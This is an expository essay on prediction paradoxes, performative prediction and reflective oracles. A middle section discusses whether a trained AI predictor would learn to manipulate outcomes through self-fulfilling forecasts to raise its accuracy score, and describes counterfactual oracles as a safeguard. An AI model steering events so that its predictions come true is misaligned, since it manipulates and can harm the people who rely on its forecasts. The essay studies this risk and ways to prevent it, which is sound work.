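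Secrecy works if the predictor can maintain it. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor may physically store the correct answer in its memory and run into trouble only when it reveals the answer. Using the answer can also reveal it, as the insurer's refusal does. Even when predictions are revealed, Scriven observes that a contrary person with $n$ options can falsify at most $n-1$ different predictions. If two forecasters give a voter opposite forecasts of a yes-or-no vote, one of them will be right.

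Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox shows. Victor Gijsbers claims that undecidability, the kind found in the halting problem, lies behind every example of it. Rummens answers that some clear examples are fully decidable. The referendum appears to be one, since anyone who knows the default rule can work out exactly what will happen. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers the existing solutions inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right if "predictable" means predictable by someone whose prediction has no effect. The fixed point is missing because of how the voter reacts to the prediction, and a deterministic voter can react that way.

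### A question that each device must get wrong

Wolpert's earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), gives an impossibility result that does not assume that the subject defies the prediction or that the predictor must finish in time. It covers any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. The paper models a device as two functions of $u$, the entire history of the universe. The setup $X(u)$ covers the device's program, its data and the question it has to answer, and the conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

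Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer, such as the device's own conclusion. To infer its conclusion, the device would need a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to the question "Is your conclusion no?" No setup can do this, because concluding yes makes the correct answer no, and concluding no makes it yes.

The question does not have to mention the device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which restates the framework, explains that a device's answer at 11 a.m. divides all possible histories of the universe into two sets. Wolpert's example in the earlier article uses this division to build a question that looks like ordinary physics. He considers every state the universe could be in at 11 a.m. in which the device's display reads "yes", and uses the laws of physics to calculate what each state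 becomes by noon. The device must then answer, at 11 a.m., whether the universe at noon will be outside the resulting set. Answering yes is wrong because it puts the universe inside the set. Under classical laws, which never merge two states into one, answering no is also wrong because it leaves the universe outside.

The device gets this wrong however long it runs, even if it can consult an oracle, the event is already in the past, or its program contains the correct answer. However, each device has its own unanswerable question. Wolpert also proves that for any given quantity, some possible device can infer it, so another device could correctly answer the question that this one must get wrong.

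### Public forecasts that stay correct

Scriven considered the objection that a forecaster could avoid defeat by giving percentages instead of definite predictions, and replied that a person can defy these too. If the forecaster says the person will choose from the first half of a list $r$% of the time, the person can do so $(100-r)$% of the time. This rule fails when the forecast is 50%, because following it makes the forecast correct.

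Pollsters worried that publishing a poll would change the result, because voters might join the winning side (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the losing side (the underdog effect). In 1954 Herbert Simon proved that, under mild conditions, a pollster who knows how voters will react can publish a figure that remains correct after they react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar argument about economic forecasts the same year. Both arguments used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

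By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a set to itself has at least one fixed point if the set is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex part of a finite-dimensional space. A function is continuous if small changes in its input never cause a jump in its output. A set is closed if it includes its edges, bounded if its size is limited, and convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The percentages from 0 to 100 form such a set, and so do the ways of dividing the vote among several candidates.

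For a single percentage, the proof uses the difference $f(p)-p$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The difference is at least 0 at $p=0$, because $f(0)$ is at least 0, and at most 0 at $p=1$, because $f(1)$ is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in that range, and at that point $f(p)=p$.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ that a candidate will win, and the bandwagon effect makes the actual probability

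$$f(p)=0.3+0.5p.$$

If she announces 50%, the chance of a win becomes 55%. If she corrects her forecast to 55%, it becomes 57.5%. She can skip these steps by solving $p=0.3+0.5p$, which gives $p=0.6$. When she announces 60%, the chance is 60%. Wolpert notes that engineers who design control systems routinely deal with such effects, in response to writers who claim that a prediction about a person can never allow for the effect of that person learning it.

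The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react to forecasts she has never published. She may not be able to learn that from the record of past elections.

### When the reaction jumps

Brouwer's theorem does not apply if $f$ jumps. Suppose a city opens an extra lane whenever the announced chance of a traffic jam is 60% or more. The chance of a jam is 20% with the lane open and 90% with it closed. No forecast is correct, because a forecast below 60% keeps the lane closed and makes the chance 90%, while a forecast of 60% or more opens it and makes the chance 20%. The graph of $f$ jumps over the line where $f(p)=p$.

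The city can restore a fixed point by randomizing. Suppose that when the forecast is exactly 60%, it opens the lane with probability $q$. The forecast is then correct if

$$0.2q+0.9(1-q)=0.6,$$

which gives $q=3/7$, or about 43%. Reflective oracles, the devices in the next section, answer questions about machines that consult them, and they use the same method of randomizing exactly where a definite answer would contradict itself.

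Demski and Garrabrant would also use randomization to deal with a map that is part of its own territory. If the surveyor's map gives a probability that the road will go east, and the builders choose whichever route the map makes less likely, only 50% can be correct. At 50%, east and west are equally far from the map's prediction, so the builders can't make the map more wrong and lose nothing by tossing a coin. Game theory relies on the same indifference. In rock-paper-scissors, when one player chooses each move with probability 1/3, the opponent can do no better than to do the same.

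But if the surveyor tosses the coin herself and draws a definite route, the builders will see it and build the other one. She can be right only about the odds, and only if the builders leave the choice to chance when the map says 50%. If they always go east in that case, $f$ still jumps and no map is correct.

### Several correct forecasts

Let $p$ be the announced probability that a bank will fail, and suppose that depositors' reactions make the actual probability

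$$f(p)=3p^2-2p^3.$$

Setting this equal to $p$ and rearranging gives $p(2p-1)(p-1)=0$, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster will therefore be right whether they announce that the bank is safe or that it will fail.

The forecaster cannot choose between these forecasts by asking which is true, because each is true if she announces it. Asking for confident forecasts excludes only 0.5. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and zero for forecasts of 0 and 1. A forecaster who cares only about minimizing this error has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. Her choice will depend on something else, such as where she started or what she wants.

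*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) presents a similar concern in a more general setting. It shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and then raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. A forecaster who causes a collapse by predicting it harms the depositors, even though her prediction is correct.

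The people who hear a forecast have some power too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent can choose its pattern of responses to its own advantage. In the bank example, this means choosing $f$. If deposit insurance calmed depositors enough to cut the probability of failure to a fifth of its former value for every forecast, the only remaining fixed point would be 0, and no forecaster could correctly announce a collapse.

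### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers study the same loop as performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary supervised learning, a developer fits a model to data from a fixed source, but here the source depends on the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the cycle in which a deployed model influences its environment, the environment generates new data, and developers retrain the model on that data.

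The framework has two standards for a good model. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the data that arises when people use that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error on an example $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable, and a model $\theta_O$ is performatively optimal, if

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_O=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

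$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. On the left, the data stays fixed while $\theta$ varies, so no other model would have done better on the data that $\theta_S$ produced. On the right, the data changes with the model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as making good predictions in hindsight, and optimality as counterfactual, because optimality depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different model.

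The election forecast shows how far apart these standards can be. If the forecast had no effect on the result, the squared error would be lowest, on average, for a forecaster who announced the true probability. With $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$, the average error works out as

$$f(p)(1-p)^2+(1-f(p))\,p^2=0.3-0.1p.$$

The stable forecast is 60%, with an average error of 0.24. But the error keeps falling as $p$ rises, so the optimal forecast is 100%, with an error of 0.20. The actual chance is then only 80%, so the forecaster overstates it by 20 points. Her average error is still lower than at 60% because her announcement makes the election more one-sided and therefore easier to forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example, a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's score, and find that the optimal model balances accuracy against the bias that the prediction induces.

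Retraining tends to lead to stable forecasts. A forecaster who starts at 20% and always moves to the frequency she last observed will announce 40%, then 50%, 55% and 57.5%, and will approach 60%. Her forecasts converge because each change in the forecast changes the outcome by only half as much. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) credits Perdomo and colleagues with general conditions under which retraining converges. Without such conditions, it may not converge. If $f(p)=1-p$, a forecaster who starts at 20% will alternate between 20% and 80% forever, although 50% would have been correct. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls this kind of pattern a "cat-and-mouse game", and gives the example of a disease forecast that later looks wrong because it led to drastic public health measures.

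When there are several fixed points, retraining also settles on one that nobody deliberately chose, depending on the initial forecast. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 40% moves to 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and ends at 0%. One who starts at 60% ends at 100%, and the bank fails.

A stable forecast can have the highest error of any available forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ makes an event happen with probability $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$. Retraining leads to 50%, the only fixed point, where the average squared error reaches its maximum of 0.25. Announcing 0 or 100% gives an error of only 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, over a whole range of feedback strengths, methods that look for stable points can converge to a maximum of the error. This gives a designer who only wants low error a reason to look beyond stability, but anyone worried about manipulation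 has grounds for caution, because the forecaster lowers its error here by pushing people to one extreme or the other.

Sometimes a prediction is meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of predicting that a patient may develop a medical condition early enough to help prevent it. The article distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to bring about a particular outcome. If a hospital scored such a model only on whether its predictions came true, the model would get a lower score when its predictions helped patients avoid the condition.

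### Whether a trained predictor will learn to steer

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) applies these questions to an AI system that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. The characters argue over whether it will start making self-fulfilling prophecies, although nobody has given it any goal except accuracy.

Readers of the story also disagreed about whether such a machine would search for predictions that make themselves true. Some thought it would have no reason to, because it would treat itself as just another object in the world and look for patterns in data about itself as it does with all data. Others thought training would select for such a search, since a machine that found self-fulfilling predictions would be right more often.

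Much of this dispute depends on how developers train the machine. If they use a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its outputs can't change the data, so steering can't improve its score. If they score its predictions about the future on what happens next, its outputs affect those outcomes and therefore its score. The result then depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts a model's settings in the direction that would most reduce its error if the outcomes stayed fixed. In the election example, this leads to the stable forecast of 60%. A method that tries random changes and keeps whichever ones improve the score would favor higher forecasts and end at 100%. Reinforcement learning resembles this second method in that it rewards a system for the consequences of its outputs.

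A predictor may also drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast even if it isn't rewarded for influencing outcomes. One commenter described a machine that assumes its predictions have no effect and announces an outcome, A or B, drawn at random according to its current beliefs. A follows 99% of the time when the machine announces it, and B always does, so either announcement is almost certain to come true. But if the machine announces A with probability $p$, A occurs with probability only $0.99p$, so the machine's estimate of A's frequency keeps falling. The only fixed point is 0, and in the long run the machine announces B almost every time. If the machine gives equal weight to all past rounds, halving its estimate takes about $2^{100}$ times as many rounds as it has already seen. A machine that gave more weight to recent rounds would drift much faster.

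A machine can make self-fulfilling predictions without a detailed model of itself. Suppose a machine housed in a box on a desk has learned only that the box tends to make pessimistic predictions that come true. If someone asks it about an outcome that depends on what the box says, it may expect a pessimistic answer, give one, and turn out to be right.

### Taking away the reason to steer

A developer can remove the incentive by scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees. In this design, known as a counterfactual oracle, a random draw sometimes hides the machine's forecast from everyone until the outcome is known, and the developer trains the machine only on those forecasts. Forecasts that users see don't affect the score, so the machine can't improve its score by influencing them.

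The drawback is that the machine learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Suppose the candidate's chance of winning is 50% when no forecast is published. The machine will learn to answer 50%, but when people do see this forecast, the bandwagon effect raises the chance to 55%. If users need a figure that is correct after publication, someone still has to work out how people will react and solve for the fixed point. Even an answer that the machine has no incentive to distort can do damage once people read it, as a truthful warning about a weak bank might.

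Commenters on the Predict-O-Matic story suggested putting the restriction into the question instead. A user could ask how people would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without prediction machines, or what will happen if the user acts immediately, before another forecast can arrive. The second question works only if nobody else acts on forecasts in the meantime. When several people consult such machines, each machine has to predict what the others will announce, and their announcements may depend on what they predict it will announce.

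## Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult them

When several predictors have to predict one another, the obvious method of running each other's programs fails even with unlimited computing power. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs with access to each other's source code, the first can run the second to predict its choice. But the second is running the first, which is running the second, and so on, so neither ever shows a coin. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

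Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a cleverer way of predicting would not help. Both programs are deterministic, so each shows a definite side. If the first shows heads and the second can predict this, the second shows tails. But if the first can predict that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads.

Turing's hierarchy of oracles doesn't solve the problem either. A player can use a stronger oracle to predict an opponent with a weaker one, but can't always predict an opponent with the same oracle.

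Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same gap for predictors that learn from data. No machine at a given level of the hierarchy can compute the forecasts of the best all-round predictor for the data sources that machines at that level can generate. A machine with a stronger oracle can, but machines with that oracle can also generate new sources, and none of them can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the enlarged collection.

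### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle. To stay consistent, it sometimes answers at random.

The machines are Turing machines that can also toss coins and consult the oracle. A machine that stops outputs 0 or 1. A question consists of a machine $M$ and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Does $M$ output 1 with probability above $p$?" Write $O(M,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers 1, meaning yes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define an oracle as reflective if, for every $M$ and $p$,

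$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,$$
$$P(M=0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

In all other cases the oracle may answer 1, answer 0 or randomize. $P(M=1)$ and $P(M=0)$ are the probabilities that $M$ outputs 1 and 0 when it consults this same oracle, with each consultation an independent draw. The definition therefore gives a test for a finished oracle but not a way to build one.

If $M$ always stops, the second condition requires the oracle to answer 0 whenever $M$ outputs 1 with probability below $p$. The definition then leaves the answer open only if that probability is exactly $p$. If $M$ might run forever, the answer can be open for a range of thresholds. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 in 50% of its runs, outputs 0 in 20%, and never stops in the other 30%. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 50% and 0 for thresholds above 80%. For thresholds from 50% to 80%, the definition permits any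 answer.

Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which goes back to Fallenstein and her co-authors. Each machine must have a single cut-off $q$ in the permitted range. The oracle answers 1 below $q$ and 0 above it, and can randomize only at $q$. If $q$ is 65% in this example, the oracle treats $M$ as if half of its endless runs had output 1. The cut-offs give every machine a complete set of probabilities, though they provide no real information about the endless runs.

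Anyone with the oracle can find $q$ by asking about a threshold of 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow $q$ to an interval about a thousandth wide. This search uses the text of $M$ but never runs $M$, so two machines can ask the oracle about each other without starting an endless loop.

### The liar machine

By Kleene's theorem, a machine can query the oracle about itself. The liar machine $L$ queries whether $L$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let $x=O(L,\tfrac12)$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

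- If $x$ is less than 1/2, $L$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so $x=1$, which is a contradiction.
- If $x$ is more than 1/2, $L$ outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so $x=0$, which is also a contradiction.
- If $x$ is exactly 1/2, $L$ outputs each digit half the time. Neither condition applies, so the oracle may randomize.

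Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with 1 exactly half the time. That probability depends on the threshold. If a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability above 60%, then outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle must answer 1 exactly 40% of the time, so the machine outputs 1 exactly 60% of the time. The city that opened its extra lane at random restored a fixed point in the same way.

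The oracle can be right only about the odds of what the liar will do, not about what it will do on a particular run. Querying the oracle several times to estimate those odds doesn't help the liar. If it queries three times and does the opposite of the majority answer, 1/2 is still the only consistent value of $x$.

### Why such an oracle exists

A single oracle has to give consistent answers about infinitely many machines, many of which query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows the correct answer to jump from 0 to 1 as a machine's probability of outputting 1 passes the threshold. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly because of this jump.

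Kakutani's theorem is about maps that send each point $x$ to a set of points $F(x)$. A fixed point is an $x$ that belongs to its own set $F(x)$. At least one exists if three conditions hold:

1. The points form a non-empty, convex and compact set. In finitely many dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded.
2. Each set $F(x)$ is non-empty, closed and convex.
3. $F$ has a closed graph. This means that if $x_n$ approaches $x$, and $y_n$ approaches $y$, and every $y_n$ belongs to $F(x_n)$, then $y$ belongs to $F(x)$.

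For the liar machine, let $F(x)$ contain the answers that would be correct if the oracle answered 1 with probability $x$:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}\{1\}&\text{if }x<\tfrac12\\ [0,1]&\text{if }x=\tfrac12\\ \{0\}&\text{if }x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The only fixed point is 1/2. If the oracle could not randomize, the middle set would contain only 0 and 1. That set is not convex, because it lacks the points between them, and $F$ would have no fixed point.

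The full proof applies the same idea to all machines and thresholds together.

1. **Write any candidate oracle as two infinite tables.** $Q(M,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question $(M,p)$, and $V(M)$ is the probability that $M$ outputs 1. A machine's description here includes the current contents of its memory, so a machine that has taken one step counts as another machine with its own entry.

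2. **Give rules for correcting the tables.** The corrected $Q'(M,p)$ is 1 if $V(M)>p$, 0 if $V(M)<p$, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The corrected $V'(M)$ comes from looking one step ahead. If $M$ stops with a 0 or a 1, $V'(M)$ is that digit. If its next step turns it into machine $N$, then $V'(M)=V(N)$. If it tosses a coin, $V'(M)$ is the average over the two results. If it asks the oracle the question $(K,r)$ and becomes $N_1$ after the answer 1 and $N_0$ after the answer 0, then
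$$V'(M)=Q(K,r)\,V(N_1)+\big(1-Q(K,r)\big)\,V(N_0).$$
$F$ sends a pair of tables to the set of all pairs that these rules permit.

3. **Check Kakutani's conditions.** Every entry is a number from 0 to 1, so the tables form a convex and compact set. It has infinitely many dimensions, but Ky Fan extended the theorem to such sets in 1952. The rules either fix an entry or leave it free within an interval, which makes each $F(x)$ non-empty, closed and convex. For the closed graph, take a sequence of tables in which $V(M)$ approaches a limit above $p$. From some point on $V(M)$ is itself above $p$, so $Q'(M,p)$ is 1, and its limit is 1 as the rule requires. The argument for a limit below $p$ is the same, and if the limit is exactly $p$, the rule permits anything. The rules for $V'$ involve only sums and products, which have no jumps.

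4. **Read the oracle off the fixed point.** At a fixed point, the tables already satisfy their own rules. Following $M$ for one step, then two, and so on shows that $V(M)$ is at least $P(M=1)$ and at most $1-P(M=0)$. So if $P(M=1)>p$, then $V(M)>p$ and the oracle answers 1. If $P(M=0)>1-p$, then $V(M)<p$ and it answers 0. These are the two conditions in the definition.

The proof also shows why the rules constrain the oracle's answers so little for machines that never stop. For a machine that loops forever without tossing coins or asking questions, the rules require only that $V$ stay the same from one step to the next, and any number satisfies that.

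### Agents that consult the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that can choose well in a world containing other agents like it. The agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. It has a program $W(a)$ that simulates what would happen if the agent chose $a$, and a function $u$ that scores each outcome from 0 to 1. Comparing actions by what each would cause is called causal decision theory.

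The agent can't estimate the scores by running $W(0)$ and $W(1)$, because another agent inside the simulation might be doing the same to it. So it writes a machine $E$ that would run both and then output 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}.$$

$E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected score, and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, without running $E$ itself, and takes the answer as its action. Suppose action 0 earns \$20, which scores 1, and action 1 earns \$15, which scores 0.75. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

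Now let two such agents play matching pennies. Heads is action 1, tails is action 0, a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability $h_2$ if it shows heads and $1-h_2$ if it shows tails, so its machine $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{h_2-(1-h_2)+1}{2}=h_2.$$

In effect, the first player asks the oracle whether its opponent shows heads more than half the time, and shows heads if so. The same calculation for the second player gives $1-h_1$, so it asks whether the first player shows tails more than half the time.

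If $h_2$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads. The second player would then always show tails, making $h_2$ zero. If $h_2$ were below 1/2, the first player would always show tails and the second would always show heads, making $h_2$ one. Both cases are contradictions, so $h_2$ is 1/2. If $h_1$ were anything other than 1/2, the second player would always show one side and $h_2$ would not be 1/2, so $h_1$ is 1/2 as well. Each player asks one question and stops, and the oracle answers both questions at random.

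A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A strategy can be mixed, meaning it assigns a probability to each action. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. A player whose opponent does this wins half the time whatever they do, so neither has a reason to change.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two actions each, these agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions meet the definition of a reflective oracle. They extend the agents to more actions by comparing the actions two at a time. Classical game theory begins with a list of players and lets each one randomize. Here the players are ordinary parts of the world program, no more special than "rocks or clouds", and the oracle supplies the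 randomness.

An agent needs the oracle to pick the action with the higher expected score, as well as to find the scores. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the agent can't make this choice by itself when the scores tie. It can calculate each score as accurately as it likes, but however many digits agree, the next one might differ. In matching pennies the scores tie at the equilibrium, so an agent that waited to find out which was higher would wait forever.

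We can also use games to find oracles. Suppose we have a finite set of $n$ questions about machines that always stop and that each ask at most $B$ questions, all from the set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers. One player stands for each question, and the extra players ensure that there are copies of its strategy, so that a machine can ask the same question several times. The liar machine's single question becomes a three-player game. Any method for solving finite games therefore finds the answers a reflective oracle could give to such a set.

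### Answers that a program can approach but not compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities, even roughly. Suppose one could calculate $O(M,p)$ to within 1/3. Then a liar machine could calculate the oracle's answer about itself instead of querying the oracle, and output 0 if the calculated value was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This machine involves no randomness, so it always outputs the same digit, and the oracle's answer about it must be definitely 0 or definitely 1. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two, so the machine always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the oracle being correct. A liar machine that queries the oracle gets only a random draw, so it can't use the underlying probability to choose a definite output.

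But a program can approach the right answers. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converge to it, even though the program may never be able to tell how close its current guess is. The halting problem is limit computable. A program can run a second program step by step, guessing "runs forever" until the second program stops and "stops" from then on. The guesses are eventually right in every case, but someone who sees "runs forever" never knows whether that guess will change.

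Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues say this was a surprise because the original proof seemed to leave open whether reflective oracles lay beyond the whole standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

The program puts all possible questions in a numbered list and searches through partial oracles. At stage $k$, a partial oracle answers only the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $1/2^k$. The program tests it by running each machine in those questions for $k$ steps. It counts a run as unfinished if the machine needs more steps or queries the oracle on a later question, and it also allows for rounding errors. The test therefore never underestimates how much is still undecided, so a partial oracle that fails it cannot be the start of a reflective oracle.

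If a partial oracle passes, the program looks for a more precise one at stage $k+1$ that agrees with it up to rounding. If there is none, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program can revise its choice at any stage only finitely often, and the final choices converge to a reflective oracle. The search can't run out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions always pass. The proof still relies on Kakutani's theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists.

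The result also means that this oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine that consulted it could use that ability to calculate the oracle's answers, and the calculating liar would return. Not every reflective oracle has this limit. Wyeth and colleagues show that some are not limit computable, because an oracle's answers about machines that never stop can encode any probabilities. Someone who already knew which programs stop could encode that list in those answers.

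### What the oracle does not settle

One defect that Demski and Garrabrant found in AIXI is that it is made of more powerful "stuff" than its environment. Reflective oracles remove this defect, because the agent and everything around it are machines of the same kind. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, while Emmy has to think with a small part of her world.

Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but argue that a theory of perfect reasoners inside their own environment can help to separate the effects of limited computation from the effects of being embedded. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but suggest that it might lead to practical methods because a program can approximate it. The first argument is stronger, because at stage 10 of the search there are about $10^{30}$ possible partial oracles, covering ten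 questions, and there is no guarantee at any stage that the answers are close to the final ones.

Another difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they crash. For each driver, the machine $E$ outputs 1, meaning "left", with the probability that the other driver keeps left. Three oracles are consistent with this. One sends both drivers left, one sends both right, and one has each choose at random. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

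The definition doesn't single out one of these oracles, but the agents must all use the same one. If one driver consulted an oracle that sends everyone left and the other an oracle that sends everyone right, both would expect to pass safely and they would crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They think it more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment, and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or for the parts of one mind. The suggestion about culture is plausible in the driving example, because people in the same country share a convention about which side to use. But a convention usually has a history, and the theory doesn't explain how agents would come to share an oracle.

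Even with a shared oracle, consistent predictions may lead to a bad outcome, as with the self-fulfilling forecasts about a bank. In the third case, both drivers predict each other's odds correctly and still crash half the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing a different oracle doesn't help. Suppose two players score 0.75 each if both cooperate and 0.25 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting scores 0.25 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. With cooperation as action 1, $E$ therefore outputs 1 with probability (−0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.375, and every reflective oracle tells both players to defect. The oracle's predictions are accurate, so the fault is in the agents' rule for comparing actions, which takes the other player's choice as fixed.

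The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* starts from the result that these agents reach Nash equilibria and examines whether they could do better. Another post, *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, describes an attempt to construct a "cooperative oracle". The difficulty was in building a true reflective oracle that would make players adopt a given fixed point. The construction needed several assumptions, and the post describes the assumption that strategies change continuously as the least realistic. It fails in matching pennies, for example, where a player's best choice jumps from tails to heads as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2.

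A variant in *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* leads to correlated equilibria, in which players act on linked random signals and no player gains by ignoring their own signal. A traffic light, for example, lets two drivers at a crossing take turns, whereas both would sometimes go at once if each tossed a separate coin to decide. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the variant allows better outcomes but doesn't rule out the bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect.

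## Learning about a world that contains the learner

The agents that use a reflective oracle to play matching pennies already have a program that describes their whole world, including their opponent. Most agents have to learn about their world from what they observe. This is harder for an embedded agent because its own behaviour is part of what it has to learn about. If the world also contains other learners, their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the agent.

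### What a prior must contain

Realizability is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. It was easy to accept for the robot at the door. In a world with other agents, it requires a grain of truth, which means the agent's prior must assign positive probability to the true behaviour of the world, including those agents.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the true world produces a sequence of observations $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the agent gives to $x$ at the start, averaged over all its hypotheses. If the true world has prior weight $w$, then for every $x$

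$$\xi(x)\ge w\,\mu(x).$$

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under a condition of this kind, the agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the world does not have to be stable or repetitive, so it can contain other agents that are still learning.

The prior weight $w$ that the agent gives the true world also limits its total prediction error. One measure of error is the number of extra bits needed to record the observations using the agent's predictions instead of the true probabilities. On average, the total over all time is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. If the agent gives the true world a prior weight of 1/1024, the average total is at most 10 extra bits, however long the agent runs.

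These guarantees cover only what happens when the agent acts as it does, not the results of actions it never takes.

A grain of truth is also harder to arrange for an embedded agent. A dualistic agent's environment stays the same whatever prior the agent starts with. But if the hypotheses also describe the agent, changing the prior can change the agent's choices, which are part of the truth the prior has to include. Adding the missing hypothesis may therefore make it false.

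### Why AIXI lacks a grain of truth

All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so another program can compute estimates of their probabilities that rise towards the right value and never fall. The same is true of AIXI's averaged prediction, so a world containing a machine that *predicts* as AIXI does causes no difficulty.

AIXI's *actions* do not have this property. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to compare their expected rewards, and a program whose estimates are still changing may never determine which is higher. So none of AIXI's hypotheses exactly describes a world containing AIXI or another agent like it. The convergence theorem doesn't apply in such a world, and several AIXIs playing against one another are not guaranteed to reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

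AIXI might still succeed without a guarantee. In one forum debate, a commenter argued that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with a robot that behaves almost exactly as AIXI would. If AIXI came to believe one of these hypotheses, it could learn that it has a body and that its decisions will stop having effects if its actuator breaks. Another commenter replied that matching a longer record of observations would require a closer approximation to AIXI, and therefore a longer program with less prior weight. He added that the simulated robot does the acting in such a world, so AIXI's own choices make no difference and it has no reason under that hypothesis to prefer one action over another. This second objection is harder to answer because it would hold even if the approximation were very good.

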